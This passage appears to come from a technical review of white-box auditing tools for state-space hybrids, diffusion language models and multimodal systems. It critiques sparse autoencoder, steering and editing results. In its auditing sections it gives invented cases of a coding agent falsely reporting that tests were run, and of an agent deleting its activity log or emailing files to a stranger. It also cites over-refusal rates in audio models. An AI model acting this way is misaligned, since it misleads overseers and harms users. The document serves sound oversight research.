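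Koren and colleagues found that a trained model's recurrent state looked meaningless, but multiplying it by the model's embedding and projection matrices recovered a table of the pairs in the prompt. The method works like a logit lens for the recurrent state. An auditor would want to use it to find out which instructions a model retains, but a state that holds natural language may not decode as cleanly.

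They also derived that, for such a state to recall facts reliably, the embedding size multiplied by the state size must grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Doubling the number of facts therefore doubles the required product, while doubling the vocabulary from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raises it by only 10%.

### Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream

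An SAE might find different features in Mamba's residual stream than in a transformer's. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature, they looked for the best-matching Pythia feature. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features were active by the number on which at least one was.

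The researchers counted a Mamba feature as aligned if its best score was above 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 features met this threshold. They take this as preliminary support for the idea that models trained on similar data learn similar features regardless of architecture.

The scores only weakly support that conclusion. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens score 0.35 if they overlap on only 52, and the highest score was 0.41. If the two models had learned the same features, at least some pairs should have scored much higher. Nagaraj and colleagues also chose the threshold from the observed scores and did not measure how well unrelated features match. They matched each Mamba feature to the best of 32,768 candidates, which raises scores by chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on 52% of tokens would also score 0.35.

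Their second claim is that Mamba combines unrelated things in one feature because its state has limited capacity. Their example is a Mamba feature that responds to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and a capitalised fragment of Spanish. Its closest match in Pythia responds only to the line break after a time in a table. Whether this is typical matters to auditors, because mixed features are harder to label and steering with one would change several things at once.

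But the claim rests on this single pair, and the two models were not comparable. Mamba-130m has nearly twice as many parameters as Pythia-70m and four times as many layers. The SAEs differed more, with 64 features for each dimension of the residual stream in Pythia's and 16 in Mamba's. An SAE with fewer features has to combine more things in each, so the size of the dictionary, rather than the recurrent state, could produce a mixed feature. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that the mixing is too specific to come from it. Training SAEs of equal size on models of equal size would test that argument.

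SAEs are now available for much larger hybrids. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released them for every layer of seven models. Three are Qwen3 transformers, and four are Qwen3.5 hybrids, which combine attention with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. The largest hybrids have 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. The team used the same training procedure for both generations, and in almost all of the resulting SAEs, the number of features that never activate was negligible. This is good evidence that SAEs can be trained on the residual stream of a hybrid of realistic size.

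It gives less evidence about how useful the features are in those models, because both of the team's worked examples of steering use Qwen3, a transformer. In one example, the model replied to an English prompt partly in Chinese, and the team stopped this by suppressing a feature for Chinese text.

The 35-billion-parameter hybrid is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each activation to a few of many feed-forward networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that patching an activation in such a model can change which networks later layers select. An auditor could then mistake the effect of the new selection for the effect of the patched information.

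### Building a sparse autoencoder for the recurrent state

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained SAEs on the recurrent state instead of the residual stream, chiefly in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest hybrid in that study.

#### Why ordinary features do not fit

Each head of a Gated DeltaNet layer keeps its state as a matrix $S_t$, here with 128 rows and 128 columns. Every token updates it as follows:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t v_t^{\top}$$

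- $k_t$ is the key, which works as an address, and $v_t$ is the value, which is the content stored there.
- $\alpha_t$ is the forget gate, which sets how much of the old state remains.
- $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the write. The term in brackets first removes some of what the state already holds at the same address.

A later token reads the state with its query, and the output is $S_t^{\top} q_t$. Suppose a layer with a two-by-two state writes the key $(1, 2)$ and the value $(3, 1)$ at full strength:

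$$k v^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query $(1, 0)$ returns the stored value, $(3, 1)$. The query $(2, -1)$ is at right angles to the key and returns $(0, 0)$. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the value, so it has rank 1.

The features of a residual-stream SAE are vectors, so they cannot replace a write of this shape. A researcher could flatten the state's 16,384 entries into one vector and train an ordinary SAE on that. But each feature would then be a full matrix that can blend up to 128 writes, and replacing a single write with such a blend would be hard to interpret.

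Young instead built each feature, or atom, as $w_i v_i^{\top}$, the outer product of two vectors of 128 numbers. An atom then has 256 parameters instead of 16,384 and the same form as a single write. The query reads $w_i$, which corresponds to the key, and $v_i$ determines what it retrieves. The preprint's notation is inconsistent, since it prints the atom as $v_i w_i^{\top}$ but a write as $k_t v_t^{\top}$. Its derivation of the logit formula makes clear that the query reads $w_i$.

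#### The replacement test

Young trained the SAEs to reconstruct states from 5,000 passages of web text, then tested whether an atom could do the work of a real write:

1. At a position where the SAE is active, take the atom with the largest coefficient $a_i$.
2. Remove the model's own write, $\beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$, from the state.
3. Insert $a_i w_i v_i^{\top}$ in its place.
4. Run the rest of the model and measure how far its output probabilities are from those of the unmodified model.

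Young repeated this with the write deleted and with a random atom in its place. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions across three layers, the learned atom kept the output closer to the original than deleting the write did. In the ninth layer, the median KL divergence from the original output was 0.40 with the learned atom, 1.09 with the write deleted and 2.02 with a random atom.

Doing better than deletion is a modest standard. At the other two layers, the median distance with the atom was over 70% of the distance with the write deleted, so most of the disruption remained. The absolute distances are also hard to interpret because another analysis in the preprint gives medians below 0.001 for some of the atoms.

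The results differed greatly between models:

| Model | What each token writes to the state | Positions tested | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | One outer product, with a forget gate | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | A diagonal update | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | One outer product, without a forget gate | 395 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | One outer product, with a forget gate | 600 | 48% |
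| RWKV-7-1.5B | A rank-2 update | 6,591 | 45.3% |

An atom no better than deletion would win about half the time, so the test failed on the last three models. Young changed the shape of the atoms for Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 to match what each model writes, which was enough for Mamba-2 but not for RWKV-7.

The DeltaNet failure plausibly stems from the model's lack of a forget gate, which means its state accumulates everything the model has written. The best atoms pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the model's writes, but according to Young, they had learned the average direction of the accumulated writes rather than the write at a particular token.

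The failure on Qwen3.5-4B is more worrying for auditors because the model comes from the same family as the main success. Its SAE also reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's. Reconstruction error is the usual check on whether an SAE has trained well, but it did not reveal that the atoms could not replace real writes. Young suggests training the atoms to match the writes directly.

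The shape of WriteSAE's atoms may also matter less than the main result suggests. Young trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and reduced its output to the single strongest rank-1 matrix. On the same 1,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, this method won 91.36% of the time and WriteSAE won 91.25%. The atoms' shape did help on Mamba-2, where WriteSAE won at 82.9% of positions, compared with 76.3% for the ordinary SAE.

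#### Predicting the effect on the output

Because an atom has the same form as a write, Young could derive a formula for what happens when someone adds it to the state. The change in the logit of a particular token is approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx G \,\langle w_i, q_t\rangle\,\langle v_i, u\rangle$$

$G$ is the share that remains after forgetting, $q_t$ is the query of the token that reads the state, and $u$ is the output token's row in the unembedding matrix. Suppose two tokens have passed, with forget gates of 0.9 and 0.8, so that $G = 0.72$. If $w_i = (1, 0)$ and $q_t = (0.6, 0.8)$, the query's match with the atom is 0.6. If the atom's content matches the output token with a strength of 0.5, the logit rises by $0.72 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.216$, which increases the token's odds by about 24%. A query of $(0, 1)$ would not read the atom, so the logit would not change.

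Young reports that the formula explains 98% of the variance in measured changes. The main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but the appendix shows that Young estimates $G$ from the data, separately for each combination of prompt, atom and output token. In a test that used the formula to choose what to write at a single position, the direction of the change was correct in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16. On Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, the formula was less accurate than always predicting the average change.

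The direction alone is sometimes enough to steer the model. Young used the formula to choose a write that should promote a particular word, then inserted it at three consecutive positions with three times the strength of a normal write. For words that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the word rose from 33.3% to 100%. Words with much lower initial ranks never appeared, and the same intervention had no effect on Mamba-2.

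Paulo and colleagues steered Mamba's state two years before Young's experiment, using a difference between prompts, whereas Young used a direction from a formula. Young calls the later experiment the first known to the author to steer the stored state in a state-space or hybrid layer.

#### Atoms that do not recur

When Young retrained the SAE from a different random initialization, fewer than 1% of the original atoms had a close counterpart in the new set. However, the number of atoms that resembled the model's writes stayed roughly the same.

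An auditor who reported that a suspicious atom was active could not expect a colleague with a newly trained SAE to find it. The auditor would have to share the original SAE, or describe the behaviour for the colleague to search for. Young cites earlier evidence that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so the problem is not unique to recurrent states.

### From small models to audits

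Some findings from small models should hold at any size because they follow from the architecture. Any Mamba layer with a convolution before its state can move information to the next token before storing it, so an auditor should patch both the convolution and the state. The same arrangement makes it difficult to cut a single link between two tokens.

Young's replacement test worked in Qwen3.5-0.8B but failed in a model five times as large from the same family, although it was tried on only one head of the larger model. The atoms that best matched the model's writes were also less similar to them in larger models. Their median cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, fell from 0.26 in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 0.15 at 4 billion and 0.09 at 27 billion.

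Most of these experiments also start from knowledge that an auditor lacks. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could patch names because they knew the task and how to write a second prompt with a different answer. To do the same for a hidden loyalty, an auditor would need one prompt that triggers it and one that does not, and finding the first is much of the work of an audit. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, the researchers knew which name made the model answer incorrectly. The models also had not been trained to conceal anything.

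The patching studies also used short prompts, so their results don't show how long an instruction can survive in the recurrent state. To test this, researchers could give the model an instruction followed by thousands of unrelated tokens, then try to recover the instruction separately from the stream and from the state.

A larger comparison is now practical with two Qwen models, the transformer Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. Both have residual streams of 4,096 dimensions and public SAEs with about 64,000 features per layer, and neither is a mixture-of-experts model. Researchers could plant the same behaviours in both and give each model's SAEs to the same investigator. The two generations differ in more than their layers, so a difference in how much the SAEs helped would not prove that recurrence was the cause. But if the SAEs helped equally on both, auditors would have direct evidence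 that an existing white-box tool remains useful on a hybrid of realistic size.

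## Experiments on diffusion language models

Auditors can attach white-box tools to the residual streams of LLaDA and Dream, but these models recompute every vector at each denoising step. An auditor therefore has to decide which step to read, and a tool fitted at one step may not work at another.

### The training loss and the generation loop

Training masks each token of a text $x_0$ with probability $t$, a rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. If $x_t$ is the damaged text and $M(x_t)$ the set of its masked positions, the loss is

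$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M(x_t)} \log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right].$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, the mask rate $t$ is 0.5 and two tokens are masked. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their losses are 0.69 and 1.39, which sum to 2.08. Dividing by $t$ gives $2.08/0.5 = 4.16$. This division compensates for the smaller number of masked tokens at low mask rates.

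To generate text, the model repeats two operations while the step number $k$ counts down to zero:

$$\tilde{x}_0 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{t_k}), \qquad x_{t_{k-1}} = \text{Remask}(x_{t_k}, \tilde{x}_0;\ t_{k-1})$$

The first operation produces a complete draft $\tilde{x}_0$, and the second masks enough of its tokens again to match the next step's masking rate. The finished text consists of the tokens kept at each step, and the rest of every draft is discarded.

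### Where to train a sparse autoencoder and when to steer

In *DLM-Scope*, published in February 2026, Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE for each diffusion model, one on activations from masked positions and one on activations from visible positions. Which kind an auditor uses probably affects what they can learn. All masked positions start from the same embedding, so differences between their activations come from the surrounding text and should relate to what the model is about to write. Activations from visible positions also reflect the tokens already there.

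The distinction between masked and visible positions is less clear in Dream. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie et al., 2025) explains that the model keeps a convention of left-to-right models, in which the vector at position $i$ predicts the token at position $i+1$. If position 5 is visible and position 6 is masked, the prediction for position 6 comes from position 5. An SAE trained only on Dream's masked positions never receives that vector.

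The activations also depend on how much of the text is masked. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small diffusion models of one to three attention layers without giving them the diffusion step as input. After the first layer, a linear probe on the vector at a single position could recover the fraction of the whole text that was masked. Shifting the vector along the direction that encodes this fraction changed how uncertain the model's predictions were, so the model uses this information.

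A probe fitted to finished text could respond differently on the first diffusion step, when the reply is entirely masked. Wang and colleagues trained each sparse autoencoder on all mask rates together. In image generation, *DifFRACT* (2026) instead gives its feature dictionaries the diffusion step as an input, and researchers could also try this on text.

To steer, Wang and colleagues add a feature's direction at every step $k$:

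$$X_{\ell,k}^{\text{steer}} = X_{\ell,k} + \alpha\, m_f\, s_k v_f^{\top}$$

$X_{\ell,k}$ holds the vectors of all positions at layer $\ell$, $v_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $m_f$ adjusts the scale. The vector $s_k$ has a 1 for each position to steer and a 0 elsewhere. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues steered every position in Dream but only the masked positions in LLaDA.

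### What the autoencoders captured

Wang and colleagues compared Dream-7B with Qwen-2.5-7B, and LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features at six layers of each model, using 150 million tokens of text, and tried six limits on how many features could be active at once.

One test replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's copy and measures the change in the model's loss. In left-to-right models, the loss usually rises because the copy is imperfect. In the early layers of both Dream and LLaDA, the loss fell when few features were active. A perfect copy would leave the loss unchanged, so this drop doesn't mean that the SAEs were more accurate there. In LLaDA, the change shrank towards zero as more features became active. An auditor who ran the model with an imperfect copy in place would be examining a slightly different model, so it is safer to read the features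 without inserting the copy.

Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict which passages would activate the feature. In the published examples, the model was right about 13 of 14 passages for a feature described as the "Internet of Things". For a feature described as the letter "e", it predicted that all 14 passages would activate the feature, but only four did. People can therefore label some features of a diffusion model much as they do in other models. The test did not include planted behaviours, so it doesn't show whether the features would help in an audit.

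### Steering scores and the problem of dose

Wang and colleagues report that steering often works better in diffusion models than in left-to-right ones. They steered each model while it continued neutral phrases such as "Studies indicate that", then measured how much more the text expressed the feature's concept ($C$) and the relative fall in perplexity ($P$). Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is. The overall score is $C + 0.3P$, so a loss of fluency lowers it.

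| Layer | Concept gain, Qwen | Concept gain, Dream (visible / masked SAE) | Overall score, Qwen | Overall score, Dream (visible / masked SAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 / 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.24 |
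| 27 | 0.03 | 0.33 / 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.38 / 0.29 |

Across the first five of these layers, the average concept gain is 0.20 for Qwen and 0.19 or 0.20 for Dream, depending on the SAE. Dream's higher overall scores in that range come mostly from smaller losses of fluency. In layer 1, for example, steering raised Qwen's perplexity by 39% and Dream's by about 10%. Concept gain differs greatly only in layer 27, because steering almost stopped working in Qwen there.

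Wang and colleagues describe the advantage in deep layers as typically two- to tenfold, but the table doesn't support that for Dream. Dream's best score in layer 23 is 1.6 times Qwen's, and in layer 27 Qwen's score is negative, so a ratio would be meaningless.

The comparison between LLaDA and LLaMA also depends on fluency. In layer 1, LLaMA's concept gain was 0.08 but its overall score was −2.29, so by the formula its perplexity must have risen almost ninefold. In the second-deepest layer tested, LLaDA had a larger concept gain than LLaMA (0.21 or 0.25 against 0.17) and a higher overall score (0.17 or 0.20 against 0.04).

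#### How much steering each model received

The diffusion and left-to-right models may not have received comparable amounts of steering. In these tests, the diffusion models wrote 30 tokens over 30 steps. Steering all 30 reply positions at every step adds the direction 900 times. Steering only masked positions, with one token filled in per step, adds it $30 + 29 + \dots + 1 = 465$ times. Steering a left-to-right model once for each token it generates adds it 30 times.

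These totals exaggerate the difference, because the additions do not accumulate from one step to the next. Each step starts again from the tokens, and only the tokens chosen under steering carry its influence forward. Wang and colleagues also give single examples of the same feature with 10, 30 and 50 steps, and the feature appeared less often in the text as the number of steps increased. If the dose simply grew with the number of steps, the feature should have appeared more often.

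Repetition could also help if the diffusion model keeps its most confident predictions first. Steering can raise the probability of a concept word at many positions, and such a model can then keep the word wherever it fits best. A left-to-right model, by contrast, has to choose each word before it moves on. Researchers could test this explanation by steering the diffusion model while making it fill in its reply from left to right.

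Wang and colleagues state that they used the same range of steering strength $\alpha$ for both kinds of model, but the settings they list for the additional experiments are 2.0 for Qwen and mostly 3.0 for Dream. A fairer test would vary the strength in each model and compare concept gains at the same loss of fluency. Until someone does this, the results support that SAE steering works in diffusion models, but not that it works better there.

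### Features that change between steps and after fine-tuning

A token's features can change even after the token is fixed, because later steps recompute its vector with more of the surrounding text visible. Wang and colleagues tracked these changes while Dream solved 800 school mathematics problems. Dream used 128 steps and filled in one token per step. They compared the sets of most active features at consecutive steps, with the same kind of overlap score that Nagaraj and colleagues used for Mamba and Pythia.

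Dream solved 8% of the problems when it filled in positions in random order, and 56% and 59% with two orders that started with the positions where it was most confident. Under the random order, features changed little between steps. Under the other two orders, the features of masked positions changed early and then settled. But features in deep layers continued to change after the tokens were fixed.

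An auditor who reads features only after the reply is complete could therefore miss some that were active when the model chose a word. However, Wang and colleagues found that the most active feature at each position usually stayed the same. They suggest that feature changes might indicate how well an order will perform, but three orders are too few to establish that. The random order also produced much worse answers, which could account for some of the difference.

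SAEs trained on the base version of Dream mostly worked on its instruction-tuned version. In five of the six layers, they affected the loss about as much as SAEs trained on the tuned version. In layer 27, they did noticeably worse, especially on replies to instructions. Steering Dream also scored highest overall in this layer. An auditor who wants to steer there should train a new SAE on the tuned model, particularly if the behaviour under investigation came from fine-tuning.

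### How much Dream inherits from Qwen

Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, and Ye and colleagues kept the one-position shift to preserve what Qwen2.5 had learned. A tool that works on both models may therefore work on Dream because Dream retains some of what Qwen2.5 learned. This makes Dream weaker evidence of portability than LLaDA, which its developers trained from scratch.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, measured how much of a model's mechanism remains after this post-training. For each of four tasks, they used a gradient-based method to find the 1,000 connections between components that contributed most to the answer in each model. They also calculated the average layer of the contributing components. The numbers of shared connections below follow from the overlap scores they report.

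| Task | Connections shared, out of 1,000 | Average layer, Qwen | Average layer, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence with the right name | about 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Give a year later than one in the prompt | about 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Fill a gap between two passages | about 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Combine given numbers to reach a target | about 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |

On the name task, disabling the shared connections reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling the same number of unshared connections left it at 92.4%. On the number task, Dream reaches its answers by an almost entirely different route, and much earlier in the network. Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA, a diffusion model made from it, showed the same shift towards early layers on the last two tasks. The measurements cover only problems that both models solved, about a fifth of the total on the number task.

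The changes also affect the logit lens. Kong and colleagues applied it to individual components important for each task. On the name task, some components in Qwen pointed clearly to names such as "Dan" and "Ben". Two of Dream's most important components pointed to "Browser" and "Kremlin", although Dream answered 90% of the questions correctly. Evidence about the answer seems to be spread over more components in Dream, so an auditor who inspects them one at a time may find nothing relevant.

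LLaDA avoids the inheritance problem, but it differs from LLaMA in its training data as well as in how it generates text. The most convincing findings are those that appear in both pairs. Running Qwen's SAEs unchanged on Dream would test for inheritance directly. If they reconstructed Dream's activations about as well as Dream's own SAEs do, that would indicate that many of the features came from Qwen.

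### Edits that work on the first step and then fail

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) provides the clearest example of a technique that carries over only in part. Park and Jo studied the same two pairs of models. They first looked for where each model recalls a fact by adding noise to the subject's name and restoring one group of activations at a time. In all four models, the early to middle feed-forward layers mattered most, at the last token of the name. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts about which both models in a pair were equally confident.

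Park and Jo then changed facts by editing the weights at that place. Suppose the edit is meant to make the model say that Lionel Messi plays for "Inter Miami". For a diffusion model, they put two masked positions after the prompt and fitted the edit so that the model predicted "Inter" at the first and "Miami" at the second. But when the model generates the answer, it might fill in "Inter" first and then predict "Miami" from partly filled text, which was not used in fitting the edit.

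The table gives the share of successful edits for 200 facts at each answer length. "Corrected" refers to edits that Park and Jo also fitted on partly filled answers.

| Tokens in the new answer | LLaMA | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | – | 1.00 | 0.97 | – |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
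| 4 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

A separate test on LLaDA supports this explanation. Park and Jo took edits after which the model predicted every token correctly with the whole answer masked, then revealed the first correct token. At least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33% to 53% of cases, depending on answer length. The correction reveals a random selection of the answer's tokens during fitting. It worked better than always revealing tokens from left to right, and it helped under all five filling orders Park and Jo tried.

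A standard test would have missed the failure, because about 98% of the answers in the usual benchmark for fact editing are a single token long for LLaDA. A steering direction or probe fitted only on fully masked replies might similarly fail halfway through generation, and a test with one-word answers would not reveal it. Fitting the tool on replies at many stages of completion is a sensible precaution, although Park and Jo tested this only for editing.

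### Following information from both sides

Attention tools also run on diffusion models, but must account for text on both sides of a position. Catruna and Radoi studied induction, in which a model finds an earlier copy of a pattern and repeats what came next. If a text contains "W X A Y" and later "W X ___ Y", the missing token should be "A". They trained diffusion and left-to-right models with the same architecture on the same data, then tested the models on random tokens so that only the repetition could help.

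In the two-layer diffusion models, seeing the repeated pattern raised the probability of the correct token about 80-fold on average when the neighbours on both sides were visible. With only the left neighbours visible, the increase was about ninefold, compared with about 32-fold in the left-to-right models. The diffusion models did equally well when the complete copy came after the gap instead of before it.

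Catruna and Radoi traced this ability by examining attention patterns and replacing the output of one head at a time with its average. One head in the first layer carries information about the token to the left of the gap, and another does the same for the token to the right. Heads in the second layer use both to find the matching pattern. They then built prompts in which the left neighbour supported one answer and the right neighbour another. The model gave the two answers similar probabilities, and disabling either first-layer head shifted the prediction towards the answer that the other head supported.

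If two routes in a diffusion model supply the same answer, an auditor who disables only one may see little change. An auditor who patches only earlier positions, as would be natural in a left-to-right model, could also miss the source of a behaviour entirely.

### Logging and judging the drafts

A judge that reads a finished transcript from a diffusion model does not see the order in which the model filled in the reply or the drafts it discarded. Suppose an auditor asks a coding agent whether it ran the tests before reporting that they passed. In this invented run, the model fills in two of six tokens at each step:

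| Step | Complete draft | Tokens fixed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No I did not run them | I, them |
| 2 | Yes I ran all of them | I, ran, of, them |
| 3 | Yes I ran all of them | All six |

The transcript contains only the last line of the log. Anyone who runs the generation loop can save the other lines without access to activations. For a 128-token reply written in 32 steps, the complete log is 4,096 tokens long. An auditor could save space by recording only the predictions that change.

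The model predicts each masked position separately, so its first draft can combine parts of different answers and should not be treated as a suppressed confession. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, sampling the two words separately produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. In the invented run, "No" might also have been only slightly more probable than "Yes" on the first step. The log should therefore include probabilities, and the judge needs instructions for reading text the model never completed.

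Researchers could use a blind test to find out whether drafts improve an audit. They could plant a behaviour in a diffusion model and have one judge read only the transcripts while another also reads the drafts. They would need to include harmless models, because 32 drafts per reply give a judge many more chances to find something that looks suspicious.

The filling order may be less informative than the drafts. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) recorded this order for LLaDA on a mixture of ordinary and harmful requests, with 128-token replies and 32 steps. The average position of the newly filled tokens moved steadily from left to right, almost identically for both kinds of request, so an auditor could not have used this average to distinguish them. The average could still miss unusual choices within a single reply, such as a conclusion that the model fixes long before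 the text around it. Auditors should also record the block size, since a model that completes one block after another will show a left-to-right pattern for that reason alone.

### Prefills and written reasoning

An auditor can prefill any part of a diffusion model's reply, but only if they control the generation process. Xie and colleagues found that LLaDA could not put a particular phrase at a stated position in the middle of its reply when they asked for it only through the prompt. They also found that refusal training can fail in different ways in diffusion models, so auditors should not assume that results from left-to-right models apply to them.

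Written reasoning is harder to interpret in a diffusion model than in a left-to-right model, where reasoning that comes before the answer is at least available when the model generates the answer. A diffusion model may settle on an answer first and then fill in reasoning that leads to it. LLaDA's tendency to fill in text from left to right makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because even the first draft contains a prediction for the answer.

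This lets auditors run a test more directly than they can in other models. They could fix the words "The answer is" near the end of the reply, leave the answer masked, and record the model's prediction for it at every step. If the prediction is "42" with high probability on the first step and never changes, the written reasoning probably did little to produce it. If the prediction changes just after a particular calculation appears, the model may have used that calculation.

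The recorded values would only suggest a cause. To test it, the auditor could put an error into the reasoning, hold the edited text fixed and let the model fill in the answer again, much as Anthropic did with Petri. The auditor could also insert a wrong answer, hold it fixed and leave the reasoning masked. If the model then writes a fluent argument for the wrong answer, its ordinary reasoning is less trustworthy as a record of how it reached a conclusion. The fixed words could affect the result by making the model settle on an answer early, so the auditor should repeat the test with the answer in a different place.

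## Experiments on multimodal systems

The main questions for multimodal systems are how to create and evaluate non-text inputs and outputs, and whether white-box tools fitted on text still work on them.

### How models take in images and sound

Most multimodal models attach an encoder to an existing language model. These systems usually read images and reply in text. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) explain in *LatentLens* that a small network called the projector converts the encoder's vectors to the width of the residual stream. The projector can be a single matrix, and it can be trained without changing any other weights. Auditors may therefore already have tools for the language model inside such a system.

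Other models convert images into discrete tokens and use one set of weights to predict the next token, whether text or image, so they can produce images as well as read them. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studies three of these: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). Developers also use the label "unified" for models with mostly separate weights for text and images, so an auditor should check which weights produce which output.

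### Making the test inputs

Petri's auditor writes text. To audit a model that accepts other inputs, it would also have to supply photographs, screenshots or recordings. Evaluation software can already handle such files. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect AI* supports images, audio and video, and includes a tool for operating a computer. But someone still has to make files with the content each test requires.

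*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents each of 972 harmful requests in 24 forms that combine text, images, video and speech. The image and video generators often failed to convey the request because they left out an object or showed a related but wrong one. Two checking models both accepted only 80.6% of the images and 73.5% of the videos on the first attempt. An auditor that generates images during a conversation needs a similar check, or it may record a harmless reply to an image that lacked the trigger.

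The target may also fail to understand a perfectly good input. Pan and colleagues separately ask it to describe what it perceives, then count harmful replies only among the inputs it understood:

$$\text{conditional rate} = \frac{\text{inputs understood and answered harmfully}}{\text{inputs understood}}$$

If a target understands 40 of 100 images and gives harmful replies to 10 of those, the conditional rate is 25%. Using the raw rate of 10% would count the target's failure to understand the other 60 images as good behaviour.

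An auditor testing a model with speech has to choose a voice as well as words. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures how often audio models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of these requests when they were spoken in a male voice and 41.8% when they were spoken in a female voice. Faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more often and MiMo-V2-Omni less often. An audit that uses one synthetic voice could miss a behaviour that depends on how the user sounds.

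### Judging screens and voices

*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) describes spoken replies that point the user to support resources and that a transcript-only audit would score as safe. When users sought a closer relationship with the model, its voice became faster, lower and softer, and listeners noticed the change.

*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) is the most direct test of judges that look at screens. It studies computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing. Five vision-language models each received the agent's instruction and a screenshot of the final screen, then decided whether the agent had completed the task. The paper calls these models auditors, but they act as judges, since they never interact with the agent. *CUAAudit* compares their verdicts with the automatic checks built into three benchmarks,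 for macOS, Windows and Linux.

| Judge | Accuracy, macOSWorld | Accuracy, Windows Agent Arena | Accuracy, OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% |

Average accuracy is 87% on macOS but only 70% on Windows. These figures are hard to interpret because Sumyk and Kosovan do not report how many tasks the agents completed. If the agents failed 70% of the Windows tasks, a judge that always answered "not done" would also be 70% accurate.

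All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones would probably read screens better, but they would still miss anything the screenshot omits. If an agent renames a spreadsheet as instructed and also emails a copy to a stranger, the final screen may show only the new name. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour would need the intermediate steps and a record of the agent's effects on other systems. CUAAudit covers only task completion, so its accuracy figures do not measure how well these judges would recognise harmful side effects.

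#### When false alarms outnumber the behaviour

Sumyk and Kosovan do not give the judges' false-positive rates, which matter most when a behaviour is rare. Suppose that an agent deletes its own activity log in 20 of 10,000 runs. A judge catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs:

| | Runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deleted the log | 20 | 18 |
| Agent did not delete the log | 9,980 | 499 |
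| Total | 10,000 | 517 |

Only 18 of the 517 flags (3.5%) are correct. An audit that reported the raw flag rate would put the behaviour at 5.2% of runs, about 26 times its true frequency. The raw rate would also be a poor way to distinguish this agent from one that never deletes logs, which would have a flag rate of 5%, only 0.17 percentage points lower. With 10,000 runs for each agent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.31 points.

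If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the estimate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

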